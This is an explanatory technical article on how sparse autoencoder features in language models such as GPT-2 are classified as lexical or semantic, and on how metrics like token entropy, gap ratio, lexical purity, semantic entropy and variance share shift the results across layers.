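# Deciding whether a learned feature is lexical or semantic, and how the choice of metric moves the boundary between layers

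## What is being classified, and four things "lexical versus semantic" can mean

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into simpler parts, called features. One sparse autoencoder (or dictionary) can hold tens of thousands of features, too many to study by hand, so researchers sort them. They often separate lexical features, which go with a particular word or token, from semantic features, which go with a meaning. This distinction can refer to at least four different contrasts, and a feature that is lexical under one can be semantic under another.

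### Tokens, layers and the two vocabulary matrices

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of this research still uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 items. Each item is a token type, and a type can occur any number of times in a text. A difference in capitalization or a leading space usually makes a separate type, so "bank" and "Bank" are separate vocabulary entries even though a reader would consider them the same word.

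The model first replaces each token with a vector, the list of numbers in that token's row of the embedding matrix. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (MLP) transforms each position on its own. Each block adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) helped make "residual stream" the usual name for this running sum. The residual stream at one position and one layer is a typical activation for a sparse autoencoder to work on.

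Before the first attention block, the vector for a token depends only on the token's identity and, in GPT-2, its position in the text. Because context enters through attention, the architecture guarantees that context dependence starts at zero and then rises. Detecting this rise is therefore not, by itself, evidence about meaning.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Some models, including GPT-2, have tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares Google's Gemma 2, which is also tied, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses two separate matrices and is therefore untied.

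### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Individual neurons in a language model are poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons, each as a direction in activation space rather than with its own neuron.

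A sparse autoencoder is a method for finding such directions. It converts an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f(x)$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$. Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, determines whether the feature fires and how strongly. The function $\sigma$ sets some values to zero. ReLU does this to negative values, JumpReLU to everything below a learned threshold, and TopK to all but the $k$ largest values at each position. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector $d_i$. When the feature fires, the autoencoder adds $d_i$, scaled by the activation $f_i(x)$, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

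Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping the number of active features low, either through a penalty on the feature activations, as in Bricken and colleagues' work, or through the hard limit in TopK. There are usually many more features than numbers in the model activation. For example, the dictionaries used in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turn 768 numbers into 24,576 features at each of the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2.

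The training objective does not refer to words or meanings. People label features "lexical" or "semantic" afterwards, using tests that examine different parts of a feature. Earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder vector. Liu and Deng treat it as an encoder vector paired with a decoder vector, because what makes a feature fire is distinct from what it contributes once it fires.

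### The logit lens

Several of the tests use the logit lens, which multiplies vectors from intermediate layers by the unembedding matrix. The model normally applies this matrix only after the last layer, but it works on any vector of the right length. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and got readable results. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, the following ones gave shallow guesses at the next token, such as a word of the right part of speech, and later ones came close to the final prediction.

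The intermediate vectors almost never resembled the input token, which suggested that GPT-2 discards the input immediately. In an addendum to the post, nostalgebraist softened this conclusion after comparing each layer with the input instead of the output. By that comparison, the jump after the first layer was far smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens.

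To apply the logit lens to a feature, we multiply its decoder vector $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary item. The product $W_U d_i$ gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the feature would promote if its contribution went straight to the output. In practice, later layers transform that contribution first. The lens can also fail on whole activations. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and points to representational drift, meaning that the same feature may take a different form in different layers.

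Tied embeddings add an ambiguity. In a tied model, a decoder vector that lies close to the embedding of "bank" will give "bank" a high score under the logit lens. The feature may record that the current token is "bank" or predict that "bank" comes next, and we can't tell which from the score alone. In an untied model, the two readings involve different matrices, so a vector can fit one without fitting the other.

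### Four invented features

Four made-up features help to keep the contrasts separate.

- The every-bank feature fires on the token "bank" wherever it occurs, in "river bank" as much as in "savings bank".
- The financial-bank feature fires on "bank" only where the word means a financial institution.
- The month feature fires on any month name whatever the context. It therefore also fires on "March" in "the March on Washington".
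- The debt feature fires across passages about debt, on "owed" and "creditors" but also on the commas and articles between them.

Real dictionaries contain features similar to all four. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares a dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations with one whose training also took the model's later layers and output into account. The first had separate features for "led by", "Posted by" and "stop by", much like the financial-bank feature. The second had features that fired most strongly on "by" or "from" in many different contexts.

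*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists a feature whose top five entries are the Italian words for January, June, December and September, plus a stray piece of markup. Bricken and colleagues found many "context features", such as one that fires throughout strings in base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text.

### Which tokens, and in which contexts

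The simplest contrast is in how many token types a feature fires on. Both bank features fire on a single type, so both are lexical in this sense. The month feature fires on a dozen or more and the debt feature on hundreds. Cho and colleagues study the extreme end of this scale, the single-token feature, which fires on one vocabulary item and its close variants. They chose it because the vocabulary provides a ground truth for exactly which token the feature should fire on. However, counting token types puts the two bank features in the same class, although only one of them tracks a sense of the word.

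A different contrast is whether a feature's activation changes when the current token stays fixed and the text before it varies. Later text makes no difference because attention in these models doesn't extend to later tokens. The every-bank and month features don't change, so by this test they are the lexical ones. The financial-bank and debt features both change.

| | Context-free: the current token settles the activation | Context-dependent: the activation varies with the earlier text |
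|---|---|---|
| One token type | every-bank feature | financial-bank feature |
| Many token types | month feature | debt feature |

The every-bank feature gets the same label under both contrasts, and so does the debt feature. The labels differ only in the other two cells, and how much this matters depends on how many features those cells contain. They seem to contain many. Bricken and colleagues were struck by how many "token-in-context" features they found, such as one for "the" in mathematical prose. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. They suggested treating such features as a two-dimensional family, with one parameter for the token and one for the context, which is close to the grid above.

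They also found that features can change cells when the dictionary grows. Small dictionaries had features that fired on apparently every instance of one token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, the P feature split into many features, each for P in a particular context. The model was the same throughout, so the number of context-free features depends partly on dictionary size.

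### What makes a feature fire, and what it does to the output

Both axes of the grid describe the input, but a feature also affects the output, and the tokens it affects may be quite different from those it fires on. One of the features in *Towards Monosemanticity* fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and raises the probability of the full stop that comes next. It could be described as a journal feature based on its input, or as a punctuation feature based on its output.

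Sometimes a feature's effect on the output explains why it fires on a seemingly mixed set of words. For example, the feature for "the" in mathematical prose also fires on "special" and "this". Bricken and colleagues explain that the feature predicts noun phrases in mathematical text, which all three words tend to precede.

The four invented descriptions don't specify what the features do to the output. The month feature might raise the scores of numerals, which often follow month names. A researcher who saw only the tokens it promotes would then classify it as a digit feature. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, every feature had a readable effect on token scores, because the decomposed MLP is the last step before the output. In a deep model, a feature in an early layer acts mostly through later layers, so its direct effect on the logits may be slight or misleading.

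### Word form or meaning

Most people probably have in mind the contrast between a word's form and its meaning, which is also the hardest to turn into a test. Suppose a lexical feature is one whose behaviour is determined by the identity of a token or word form, and a semantic feature is one whose behaviour follows a meaning, either one that several word forms share or one that context supplies. The month feature then fits both definitions, because its activation depends only on the current token, but the tokens on its list have only their meaning in common.

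*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives an explicit rule in its prompt for classifying features from ten strong activations. A feature counts as semantic if one coherent concept best explains at least six of the examples and no single surface rule is sufficient. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, punctuation and named entities. Under this strict standard, the financial-bank feature would probably not count as semantic. All ten examples would contain the token "bank", so "fires on bank" would explain them all, and the labeller would not see the river-bank examples where the feature does not activate.

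Liu and Deng use "semantic" differently. They call a feature semantic when the tokens it aligns with, on the input or the output side, form a coherent cluster, and similar spelling counts toward one of their three criteria. In Gemma 2, one feature that passes has forms of "your" as its top tokens, including Thai, Lithuanian and Korean ones. Another has "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share some letters but no evident meaning. Even the every-bank feature, which is lexical on both axes of the grid, might well count as semantic under this definition.

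*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic" for features that stay active over neighbouring tokens. One example is a plant biology feature that stays active through a sentence about photosynthesis, whereas a "plural noun" feature is active only at single words and counts as syntactic. By this standard, only the debt feature is semantic, and the month feature is grouped with the grammatical ones. The two usages differ so much that the percentage of "semantic features" in one paper can't be compared with the percentage in the other.

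### Why researchers count these features

The counts matter because of a widespread view that early layers of a language model deal with surface form and later layers with meaning. Some studies take this view as a premise. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) trained one dictionary for each layer of an eight-layer model. It made the deeper dictionaries wider, from 2,688 features in the first two layers to 4,480 in the last three, on the grounds that early layers capture lexical or syntactic patterns and deeper layers capture more abstract semantics. Raw counts of semantic features would favour the deeper layers because their dictionaries contain more features overall.

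Other studies present evidence for some version of it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over token types in Pythia, a family of openly available models. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but not in models with randomised weights. This is decent evidence that training produces the trend, but it concerns only the number of token types, and Heap and colleagues say that their measure does not capture abstractness directly.

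*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that features common to 9–15 languages cluster in the early to middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, while features specific to one language cluster in the middle to late layers. The paper presents this as support for a three-stage account, in which the model converts words into language-independent meanings, processes those meanings, and converts them back into words in the target language. If that is right, there is a second boundary near the model's final layers, where the processing becomes lexical again.

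Results from a single model can also suggest different conclusions. Cho and colleagues used strict criteria that picked out 364 single-token features among nearly 295,000 in the smallest GPT-2, and found that 91% of them sit in layer 0. They connect this with layer 0 encoding token identity before attention moves information between positions. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the layer 8 features in the same public set of dictionaries fire on some token presented without context.

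The two findings are compatible. A feature may fire on many token types without needing context for any of them, as the month feature does. A context-sensitive feature may also fire on a lone token, as the financial-bank feature would if the model treats the financial sense of "bank" as the default. But the 76% gives no sign that layer 8 is largely independent of token identity, which we would expect if the 91% were the share of lexical processing that happens in layer 0.

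## Measuring which tokens a feature fires on

The every-bank feature fires on one token type and the debt feature on hundreds. To place a real feature between these extremes, researchers run text through the model, record where the feature fires, and reduce the record to one or two numbers that measure token-specificity, which is how strongly the feature's activation concentrates on few token types. Researchers use several such scores, some with the same name. These scores can give very different results for the same feature because they differ in which activations they include and in what counts as the same token.

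### Entropy over token types

Many features fire on only one token or a handful of them. Heap and colleagues noticed this and wanted a simple measure of how far a given feature departs from it. They used token distribution entropy, which they define in words. We can write it as a formula. Take the text examples on which feature $i$ fires most strongly, and let $A_i(t)$ be the feature's total activation on token type $t$ in those examples. Then

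$$p_i(t) = \frac{A_i(t)}{\sum_{t'} A_i(t')}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_t p_i(t)\,\log_2 p_i(t)$$

The first expression turns the totals into shares that add up to 1. The second is the entropy of those shares, in bits. It is 0 when one token type has all the activation, and $\log_2 k$ when $k$ types have equal shares. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of token types, which is often easier to interpret.

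Suppose a feature has 90% of its activation on " bank" (with the leading space), 6% on " banks" and 4% on " Bank". Its entropy is

$$0.90 \times 0.152 + 0.06 \times 4.059 + 0.04 \times 4.644 \approx 0.57 \text{ bits}$$

or about 1.5 effective token types. If we treat the three forms as one word, the entropy is 0. The month feature, with equal activation on twelve month names, has an entropy of $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$ bits. The maximum for GPT-2's vocabulary is about 15.6 bits.

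Twelve unrelated tokens with equal shares would also give 3.58 bits, because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares. The entropy therefore doesn't measure whether the tokens have a meaning in common. It is also 0 for both bank features, because the formula doesn't include context.

Heap and colleagues list a feature from layer 8 of a Pythia model that shows how token entropy can miss context. In its three strongest examples, the feature fires on "Development", each time in the phrase "Economic Development", and once on "Authority" as well. Its entropy on these examples would be close to 0, like that of a feature for the word "development", but its automated description refers to economic concepts and business.

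### Which activations to include

Using only a feature's strongest activations takes less compute, but it leaves out nearly all the tokens the feature fires on. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, each from a different random seed, to find which features reappear. The features that reappeared in nearly every dictionary fired on 0.44% of token positions on average. At that rate, a feature fires about 4,400 times in a million tokens, so its top 20 activations are less than half a percent of the total.

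A feature's top examples can look different from the rest. Another feature that Heap and colleagues list fires on "Security" in all three of its printed examples, but its automated description also mentions "oz", apparently because that token appeared further down the list of examples.

Gerasimov and colleagues included every position where the feature was active and calculated the entropy from counts, so a very weak activation counts as much as a very strong one. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire 100 times on " bank" with a strength of 10, and once on each of 300 other tokens with a strength of 0.1. The token " bank" would then account for 25% of the activations but about 97% of the total activation strength.

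| Activations included | Entropy | Effective number of token types |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 0 bits | 1 |
| All, weighted by strength | 0.43 bits | 1.3 |
| All, each counted once | 6.98 bits | 126 |

The same feature counts as a pure single-token feature in the first row and a very broad one in the last. Which is right depends on whether the weak activations affect the model's behavior, and the entropy doesn't measure that. It would be safer to calculate the score for several ranges of activation strength and see whether it changes.

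High entropy is also weak evidence that a feature is semantic. Gerasimov and colleagues found two main groups of features, one with low entropy and one with high. The features that reappeared across dictionaries ranged from single words and tight groups of synonyms to broader concepts that many words can express. Those that rarely reappeared ranged from punctuation and formatting to word fragments and substrings. Both ranges seem to run from low entropy to high. If they do, some high-entropy features respond to spelling. For example, a feature that fires on any token containing "ex" would have high entropy even though it has nothing to do with meaning.

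### Total or average activation

Frequent tokens have more chances to activate a feature, so it matters whether we sum the activation on each token type or average it over the token's occurrences. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) describes its score, token entropy, as based on the average activation for each token. The paper applies the score to neurons in language models with a TopK step built into most layers, which makes the neurons behave somewhat like sparse autoencoder features.

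Their formula doesn't match that description. For each token type $d$, they add up the activation $h(n)$ at the positions $n$ where $d$ occurs, and divide by $N$, the number of tokens in the whole corpus. They then turn the results into shares:

$$p_d = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n:\,t_n = d} h(n)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} h(n)} = \frac{\sum_{n:\,t_n = d} h(n)}{\sum_{n} h(n)}$$

$N$ is the same for every token type, so it cancels, leaving the token's share of total activation. Heap and colleagues use the same quantity, except that this one covers the whole corpus. A true average would divide by the number of times $d$ occurs, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does when ranking the tokens that most strongly activate a feature.

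The two versions can link the same feature to different tokens. Suppose a feature fires with a strength of 10 on each of 10 occurrences of " escrow" and 0.1 on each of 10,000 occurrences of " the". Then " the" has a 91% share by total activation, but " escrow" has a 99% share by average activation. The entropy is below half a bit in both versions, so the feature counts as token-specific either way.

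Even when a feature activates equally strongly on all its tokens, their frequency affects its entropy by total activation. If "May" made up 45% of all month names in a corpus and the other eleven made up 5% each, the month feature's entropy would be 2.90 bits by total activation but still 3.58 bits by average activation.

Both versions are valid, but they measure different things. The total shows which token we are likely to find when the feature fires, and the average shows how strongly the feature responds when a given token appears. However, a rare token can have the highest average because of one strong activation. For longer sequences, Ma and colleagues guard against this by including only token pairs that occur at least three times and triples that occur at least twice.

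Takahashi and colleagues' values are hard to compare with others for two further reasons. First, the formula requires activations that are never negative. Sparse autoencoder features of the kinds described earlier meet this requirement, but the hidden values of an ordinary language model can be negative. Second, the base of the logarithm is unclear. They report an average token entropy between 6 and 7 for most layers of their TopK models. A value of 6.5 would mean about 90 effective token types if the unit is bits, but about 665 if they used natural logarithms.

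### Merging variants and excluding fragments

Merging " bank", " banks" and " Bank" reduced the entropy from 0.57 bits to 0, but this requires a rule that merges plurals with their singulars. If we ignore only capitalization and leading spaces, " bank" and " Bank" merge, " banks" stays separate, and the entropy is 0.33 bits.

Cho and colleagues define their merging rule in this narrower way, but their implementation also groups inflected forms with a common stem, such as "follow", "follows" and "following". Such rules can merge words that differ in meaning. Ignoring capitalization, for example, merges "March" with "march" and "Polish" with "polish". Cho and colleagues list a single-token feature for "Parks" that also fires on "parking", which has the same stem but a different meaning, and on "Recreation", which has a related meaning but a different stem. A strict merging rule makes features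 look less lexical than they are, and a loose one can hide that a feature fires on several words.

A feature that fires only on the word fragment "lat", whether in "latimes" or in the surname "Dovlatov", is fully token-specific but does not stand for any word. Cho and colleagues exclude such features by requiring a complete word, which they identify by the marker that the tokenizer puts at the start of a word. In GPT-2, this marker is a leading space.

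The marker shows only where a word starts, so the first piece of a longer word passes as a complete word. Heap and colleagues list a feature for "Pul", as in "Pulitzer" and "Pulverizer", and one for "Stark", which fires on the surname and also on the beginning of "Starkville". Both would probably pass. A whole word with no space before it, such as one after an opening bracket, would fail.

### Gap ratio and lexical purity

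Cho and colleagues were interested only in single-token features, so they needed a yes-or-no test. They used the top 20 activating tokens of each feature, as recorded by Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries and examples of what activates their features. From this list they calculated two scores:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{j : t_j = t\}|}{20}$$

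Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations in the list, and $t_j$ is the token in slot $j$ after merging variants. The gap ratio measures how far the top activation exceeds the second. Lexical purity is the most common token's share of the list. A feature counts as single-token if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its token is a complete word.

It isn't clear whether the 20 slots hold occurrences in text or distinct tokens, but an ideal single-token feature fails the test either way. If they hold occurrences, the feature that fires on every "bank" fills all 20 slots with "bank" at about the same strength, so its purity is 1 but its gap is about 0. If they hold distinct tokens, the gap can be large, but "bank" and its variants would need to fill 12 of the 20 slots to reach a purity of 0.6, and few words have that many forms in the vocabulary.

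Most of the evidence suggests that the slots in the list hold occurrences of tokens rather than distinct tokens. Cho and colleagues report a purity of 1.00 for the "follow" feature, which would require 20 distinct forms of one word if each slot held a different token. They also report that the top token accounts for 92% of the activation in single-token features. With distinct tokens, this would be impossible given how gradually they show activation declining down the list. One of Neuronpedia's methods for generating explanations also uses the 24 tokens of text around a feature's maximum activation, which is consistent with a list of positions in texts.

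If the slots do hold occurrences, a gap of 0.3 should be rare. Heap and colleagues list the top three activations of many features, from both trained and randomly weighted models. For "Security" the values are 4.3750, 4.3125 and 4.3125, a gap of about 0.014 as a fraction of the largest. None of the twelve features they list for these models has a gap above 0.06. Their models and dictionaries differ from the GPT-2 ones, but it is hard to see why thousands of GPT-2 features would have gaps several times as large.

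The actual calculation may differ from the published formulas. Some of the purities Cho and colleagues report, such as 0.81 and 0.64, are not multiples of 1/20, so they can't be simple counts over 20 slots. Perhaps the gap compares distinct tokens while the purity counts occurrences. That would be a sensible test, and the every-bank feature would pass it.

Taken literally, the gap criterion compares individual token occurrences, so it favours features with one unusually strong activation. The feature for financial banks, which responds differently to "bank" in different contexts, would then be more likely to pass than the feature that fires on every "bank".

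Cho and colleagues' appendix also reports an entropy score for the same group of features, averaging 2.23 for single-token features and 2.28 for the rest. Both averages are close to 2.30, the maximum entropy for ten items in natural logarithms. The calculation seems to treat the ten strongest activations as separate items, even when they are on the same token, which probably explains why the averages differ so little. If so, the score measures how similar the ten activations are in strength, and a value near 2.3 doesn't mean that a feature fires on many token types.

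### Is the threshold conservative?

Cho and colleagues call their test conservative, partly because of a comparison with chance. They drew random shares for 20 tokens from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that add up to 1, and found that the 99th percentile of the gap ratio was 0.77. They note that their threshold of 0.3 is well below this.

We think this points the other way. A strict threshold is one that random data rarely exceed, so it should be above the 99th percentile. How often random shares exceed 0.3 depends on the exact distribution. In the simplest case, the flat Dirichlet, every division of the total is equally likely, and the probability is

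$$P(\text{gap} \geq 0.3) = \frac{\Gamma\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{0.7}\right)\Gamma(21)}{\Gamma\!\left(20 + \tfrac{1}{0.7}\right)} \approx 0.35$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. About a third of purely random features would therefore pass the gap criterion. The 99th percentile in the flat case is about 0.68, which is lower than the reported 0.77. Cho and colleagues' distribution was thus probably more uneven than the flat one, and even more of its draws would pass.

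The full test may still be strict, because a feature also has to meet the purity and complete-word criteria. But the comparison with chance doesn't cover those criteria, and it doesn't support the choice of 0.3.

### How the count changes in GPT-2 small

The number of features that pass depends heavily on the criteria. We calculated the last column ourselves, as the share of all 294,912 features (24,576 in each of 12 layers).

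| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Features | Percentage of one layer's width | Percentage of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.36% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.43% |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | No | 5,412 | 22.0% | 1.84% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.43% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

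Cho and colleagues calculate their percentages by counting features across all 12 layers and dividing by the width of a single layer, so 364 features become 1.48%. The share of all features is one twelfth of that. This method also makes models with different numbers of layers hard to compare, since a deeper model adds more layers to the count but not to the denominator.

Raising the gap threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 and the purity threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes 41% of the features. Requiring a complete word then removes 91% of the rest, reducing the count from 4,227 to 364. The features removed in this second step presumably respond to fragments, punctuation, digits and words without a leading space.

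A feature that fires on only one word fragment is clearly lexical in the sense that it follows token identity, so a study of how much of a dictionary is lexical should include such features. For that study, 4,227 is a better starting point than 364. It makes sense to leave these features out of a study of how the model represents whole words.

Of the 364 features that pass, 138 are for proper nouns, 87 for common verbs, 76 for concrete nouns, 41 for adjectives and only 22 for function words such as "the". In layer 0, about two thirds are for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 27% of the other features. Cho and colleagues suggest that these words are common enough to get a feature of their own, while the model handles very frequent words through context. This seems plausible, because Bricken and colleagues found many separate features for "the". A low count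 of single-token features therefore doesn't mean that a dictionary ignores function words.

The count is a rough estimate at best, because it also depends on how the activations were exported. Cho and colleagues re-exported the top activations with ten slots per feature and repeated the test with the same thresholds. They found 219 features using five slots, 171 using seven and 164 using ten. If purity is a simple count, some of the first drop comes from rounding, because a purity of 0.6 requires three slots out of five but five out of seven, which is 71%. The original export, with 20 slots per feature, gave 364 features, more than twice the ten-slot count, though Cho and colleagues caution that the two exports are not on a common scale.

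The decoder vectors provide some independent evidence that the test finds a distinct kind of feature, because they play no part in the selection. In layer 0, the average cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of single-token features is 0.103, compared with 0.022 for the other features. The ratio of the two groups' averages rises from 1.8 under the loosest criteria in the table to 5.2 under the strictest. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, lists high gap and purity among the distinctive signatures of single-token features, but these aren't independent evidence because the features were selected for them.

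We find this moderately convincing. The similarity is low in absolute terms, and part of it could come from the complete-word criterion if the model represents all words with a leading space somewhat similarly.

### Semantic entropy

None of these scores can distinguish the twelve month names from twelve unrelated tokens. Takahashi and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a score they call semantic entropy. They first select the tokens with a high average activation for a given neuron, using a threshold of 70% of the 99.9th percentile. For every pair of selected tokens, they calculate the cosine similarity between the two embedding vectors. They then sort the similarities into 1,000 bins, weight each pair by the product of the two tokens' frequencies $f_d$ and $f_{d'}$, and take the entropy over the bins:

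$$p_b = \frac{\sum_{(d,d') \in b} f_d f_{d'}}{\sum_{(d,d')} f_d f_{d'}}, \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Takahashi and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the neuron responds to a semantically coherent set of tokens. However, the formula measures only how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. If all pairs are equally dissimilar, they land in the same bin and the entropy is also low.

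The following examples use small invented sets, each made up of equally frequent tokens. The formula appears to include each token's pairing with itself, which has a similarity of 1, so we include those pairs.

| Selected tokens | Similarities between different tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One token | none | 0 bits |
| Three unrelated tokens | all 0.05 | 0.92 bits |
| Three near-synonyms | all 0.80 | 0.92 bits |
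| Three related tokens | 0.62, 0.68 and 0.74 | 1.97 bits |
| Twelve month names | 66 values, each in its own bin | 5.95 bits |

The unrelated tokens get the same score as the near-synonyms and a better score than the three related tokens. Exact ties would be rare in real data with such narrow bins. But similarities between unrelated tokens may well fall in a narrower range than similarities within a meaningful group, where some pairs are much closer than others. The score would then tend to favour unrelated sets.

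Semantic entropy also depends on the number of tokens. It can't exceed 1.97 bits for three equally frequent tokens, while for the month names it can reach almost 6 bits. Token frequency matters too, because a very common token's pairing with itself gets a large weight. If one of the three unrelated tokens accounted for 95% of their occurrences, the semantic entropy would fall from 0.92 to 0.46 bits. Reporting the average similarity and the number of selected tokens alongside the entropy would resolve most of these ambiguities.

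Takahashi and colleagues found lower semantic entropy in their TopK models (3.0 to 3.7) than in ordinary models of the same depth (4.3 to 4.4). The neurons in the TopK models may respond to more coherent sets of tokens, or they may just respond to fewer tokens, as the lower token entropy of these models suggests.

Takahashi and colleagues used low semantic entropy to find neurons with a recognisable theme. They labelled these neurons by hand from their top tokens, then increased their activation while the model was writing. Doing this with a neuron labelled "Number" filled the text with number words. However, they show four selected examples, with no high-entropy neurons for comparison.

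One of the four is a neuron they label with the concept "work". As evidence that it is specialised, they cite its selective response to the token "work". A neuron that responds to a single token has a semantic entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. The every-bank feature would therefore count as perfectly semantic by this score and perfectly lexical by token entropy.

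## Measuring how much context matters once the token is fixed

Token entropy is 0 for both bank features, so we can tell them apart only by comparing different occurrences of "bank". To measure context dependence, we therefore have to hold the current token fixed and see what still varies.

### What "context entropy" can refer to

"Context entropy" has no standard definition, although it sounds like a name for such a measure. At least four quantities have similar names or could reasonably be called context entropy.

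| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | How widely a feature's activation spreads over token types |
| Entropy of contexts, given that the feature fires | How varied the surrounding words or topics are when the feature is active |
| Entropy of the activation, given the token | How uncertain we still are about whether the feature fires once we know the current token |
| Entropy of the prediction | How uncertain the model is about the next token |

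Only the two middle rows are relevant to context dependence. The first row is the score that Gerasimov and colleagues, among others, use, and the last row concerns the model's output. For example, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons", which make the next-token prediction more or less certain.

### The share of variance that the token explains

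The most direct measure splits the variance of a feature's activation $f$ into two parts. By the law of total variance, if $T$ is the current token,

$$\text{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f \mid T)\big]}_{\text{within tokens}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid T]\big)}_{\text{between tokens}}, \qquad R_T = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid T]\big)}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

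The within-token part is how much the activation varies among occurrences of the same token. The between-token part is how much the average activation differs between tokens. The share $R_T$ is 1 when the current token completely determines the activation, and 0 when every token has the same average.

Suppose that "bank" makes up 0.1% of a corpus, and that the financial-bank feature fires with a strength of 10 on half of its occurrences and nowhere else. Its average activation is 5 on "bank" and 0.005 over the whole corpus, and its variance among occurrences of "bank" is 25. Then

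$$\text{within} = 0.001 \times 25 = 0.025, \qquad \text{between} = 0.001 \times 5^2 - 0.005^2 \approx 0.025, \qquad R_T \approx 0.50$$

The month feature has a share of 1, because its activation depends only on the current token. The two scores therefore rank the pair in opposite orders:

| | Token entropy | Share of variance explained by the token |
|---|---|---|
| Financial-bank feature | 0 bits | 0.50 |
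| Month feature | 3.58 bits | 1 |

By token entropy, the financial-bank feature is the more lexical of the two. By the share of variance, the month feature is.

An entropy version of the same idea gives a score of 0.84 in this example: knowing the token removes 84% of the uncertainty about whether the financial-bank feature fires, mostly because any token other than "bank" rules it out. The same behaviour can therefore score 0.84 or 0.50, depending on the metric.

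The share also depends on the corpus. If a feature fires at a constant strength on a fraction $q$ of the occurrences of one token, and that token has frequency $p$, then

$$R_T = \frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq} \approx q \quad \text{for a rare token}$$

In financial news, perhaps 95% of occurrences of "bank" have the financial sense, so the financial-bank feature would score 0.95 and look almost context-free. It therefore makes sense to calculate the share on several kinds of text.

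Rare tokens inflate the share of variance explained by token identity. A token that occurs only once has no within-token variance, so it always counts as fully explained. If we shuffled a feature's activations over $N$ positions with $K$ token types, the expected share would be $(K-1)/(N-1)$ instead of 0. With 20,000 types in 100,000 positions, that is 0.20. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences per token reduces this bias, and a shuffled control measures how much is left.

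### From neurons to features

The approach has a precedent in work on individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token in a text with a yes or a no, such as whether it contains a digit. They then calculated how much the label reduces the variance of a neuron's activation $v$:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

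Here $y$ is the label and $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens labeled yes. This is the same decomposition with two groups instead of one per token type, but it requires a good guess at the label. For the month feature, the label "is a month name" would give a reduction of 1, while "is May" would give only about 0.08 if all months were equally common.

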